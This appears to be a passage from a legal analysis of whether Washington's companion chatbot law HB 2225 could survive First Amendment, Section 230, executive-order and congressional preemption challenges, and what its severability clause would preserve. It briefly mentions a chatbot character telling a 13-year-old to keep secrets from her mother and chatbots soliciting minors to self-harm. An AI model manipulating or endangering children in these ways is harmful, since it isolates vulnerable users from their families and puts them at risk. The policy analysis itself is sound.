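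Finally, it would be hard to get all of section 4 struck down before anyone enforces it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required such challengers to address the full range of a law's applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. A company might do better to wait until the state sues it over a particular conversation. But it would then have to defend that conversation, and few companies would want to defend one in which a character told a 13-year-old to keep secrets from her mother.

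### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information provided by *someone else*, and it overrides conflicting state laws. NetChoice relied on both the Act and the First Amendment in its Arkansas case, according to KTLO's *Judge temporarily blocks Arkansas Social Media Liability Law* (2025).

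The Section 230 defence suits a social network better than a chatbot, because a network only carries what its users post, while a companion's replies come from the operator's own system. Section 230 doesn't protect anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the content, and an operator that runs the model and writes its instructions seems to meet that description. A site such as Character.AI, where users write the characters, could argue that a character's flirtatious personality came from the user who wrote it, but the model still composed the replies.

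Section 230 is an even weaker argument against the notices and crisis referrals. These requirements make operators add content of their own, and operators can comply without removing anything others wrote.

### President Trump's order

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, before Washington's lawmakers had filed the bill. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk, and in it Trump asked White House advisers to draft a bill that would override state AI laws.

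The order's child safety exemption applies only to the draft bill, which must not override lawful state protections for children, though people often describe it more broadly. The order has no matching exemption for the task force, which could in principle sue over HB 2225. The exemption also may not cover every part of the law. Section 4 is plainly about child safety, but a company could argue that the notices and crisis protocols for adults are not.

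An executive order can't repeal a state law. The task force would have to persuade a judge that HB 2225 violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and there is no federal law on companion chatbots. The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued over any state's companion chatbot law. Such a law would be an odd first target, since the administration says it wants to protect children.

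### Bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws by passing a statute, which is called preemption. A federal statute can do this explicitly or by making it impossible to obey both laws. Several proposals from 2026 would affect chatbots or state AI laws.

| Proposal | Progress | Main rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House on 29 June | Chatbots must disclose that they are not human, with other rules for minors | Disputed |
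| GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee on 30 April | No AI companions for minors | States may add protections |
| Cruz–Schatz bill | Introduced in the Senate | Limits on chatbots for under-13s; family accounts | Overrides conflicting laws, but states may protect under-13s |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Released on 4 June | Large developers must address catastrophic risks | No state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years |
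| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported in September | A duty of care for AI firms; power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |

The KIDS Act has gone furthest, passing the House 267–117, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Its supporters and critics disagree about what it would do to state laws. Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that handled it, says the preemption clause lets states pass and enforce stronger laws. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the clause "appropriately narrow" because it overrides only weaker state laws (Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*). But in May, 45 state attorneys general warned that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. Senator Richard Blumenthal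 wants no preemption in the bill (Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety*, 2026).

If Pallone is right, HB 2225 is at little risk, because its hourly notices and list of eight techniques would probably count as stronger than a basic federal duty to disclose. But a company could still dispute in each case which of two differently worded rules was stronger, and a family suing over $120 would have to pay a lawyer to respond.

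The GUARD Act would be far stricter than Washington's law. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, describes a ban on AI companions for minors and criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit minors to commit self-harm. The ban would make section 4 of Washington's law less important, though state rules could still matter for any chatbot outside the federal definition. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns for the bill, says the bill would allow states to enact their own protections.

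Of the chatbot bills, the Cruz–Schatz bill is the greatest threat to Washington's law. According to The Daily Signal, it would still allow state laws protecting children under 13. Washington's rules for teenagers, the age group that included Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta and Adam Raine, would be in doubt wherever they conflict with the federal ones.

Broader AI bills could also override HB 2225. The Obernolte–Trahan draft probably wouldn't, because it covers laws on the development of models (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*), and Washington's lawmakers removed the word "develops" from their definition of an operator. The Senate negotiators' draft might, depending on its exceptions, since it would reportedly override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In June the White House had offered to support federal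 online safety laws if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*).

None of this had become law by early December. According to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026), some senators still hoped in mid-November to attach online safety legislation to the annual defence bill before the session ends. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that bills not passed by early January expire, and their sponsors must start again in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers. That probably makes a sweeping override of state laws less likely, but a narrower one remains possible, since Senator Schatz is a Democrat. On present evidence, HB 2225 will take effect on 1 January with no federal law blocking it.

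### What section 8 would save

Section 8 is meant to preserve the rest of the law if a court finds any provision "or its application to any person or circumstance" invalid.

If a judge found the manipulation rule unconstitutional, the hourly notice, the rule on sexual content and the crisis protocol would stay in force, because each works without it. A judge could also strike only part of a rule, for example by removing "suggestive dialogue" and leaving "sexually explicit content", or by removing the weaker items from the list of eight and keeping those on secrecy and spending. The word "application" in the severability clause would let a court stop the state from enforcing the rules for adults who use a minor-directed chatbot while keeping them for children. If Congress overrode the rules only for teenagers, the same clause should preserve them for younger children.

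A severability clause is strong evidence of what the legislature wanted, but Washington's courts don't treat it as conclusive. They also ask whether lawmakers would have passed the rest of the law without the invalid part, and whether the rest still works without it. The answer to both seems to be yes for the manipulation rule, since California passed a similar law in 2025 without one. The clause would be of little use if a court struck down section 6, because the other sections would then impose duties with no penalties.

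Even a successful challenge might protect only some companies. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges can generally block a law only for the parties who sued. If NetChoice won, its members would benefit, but a companion app company outside the group would still have to comply. An order against the attorney general also wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. If a family sued a company, the company could raise the same constitutional objection, but it would have to win the argument again in that court.
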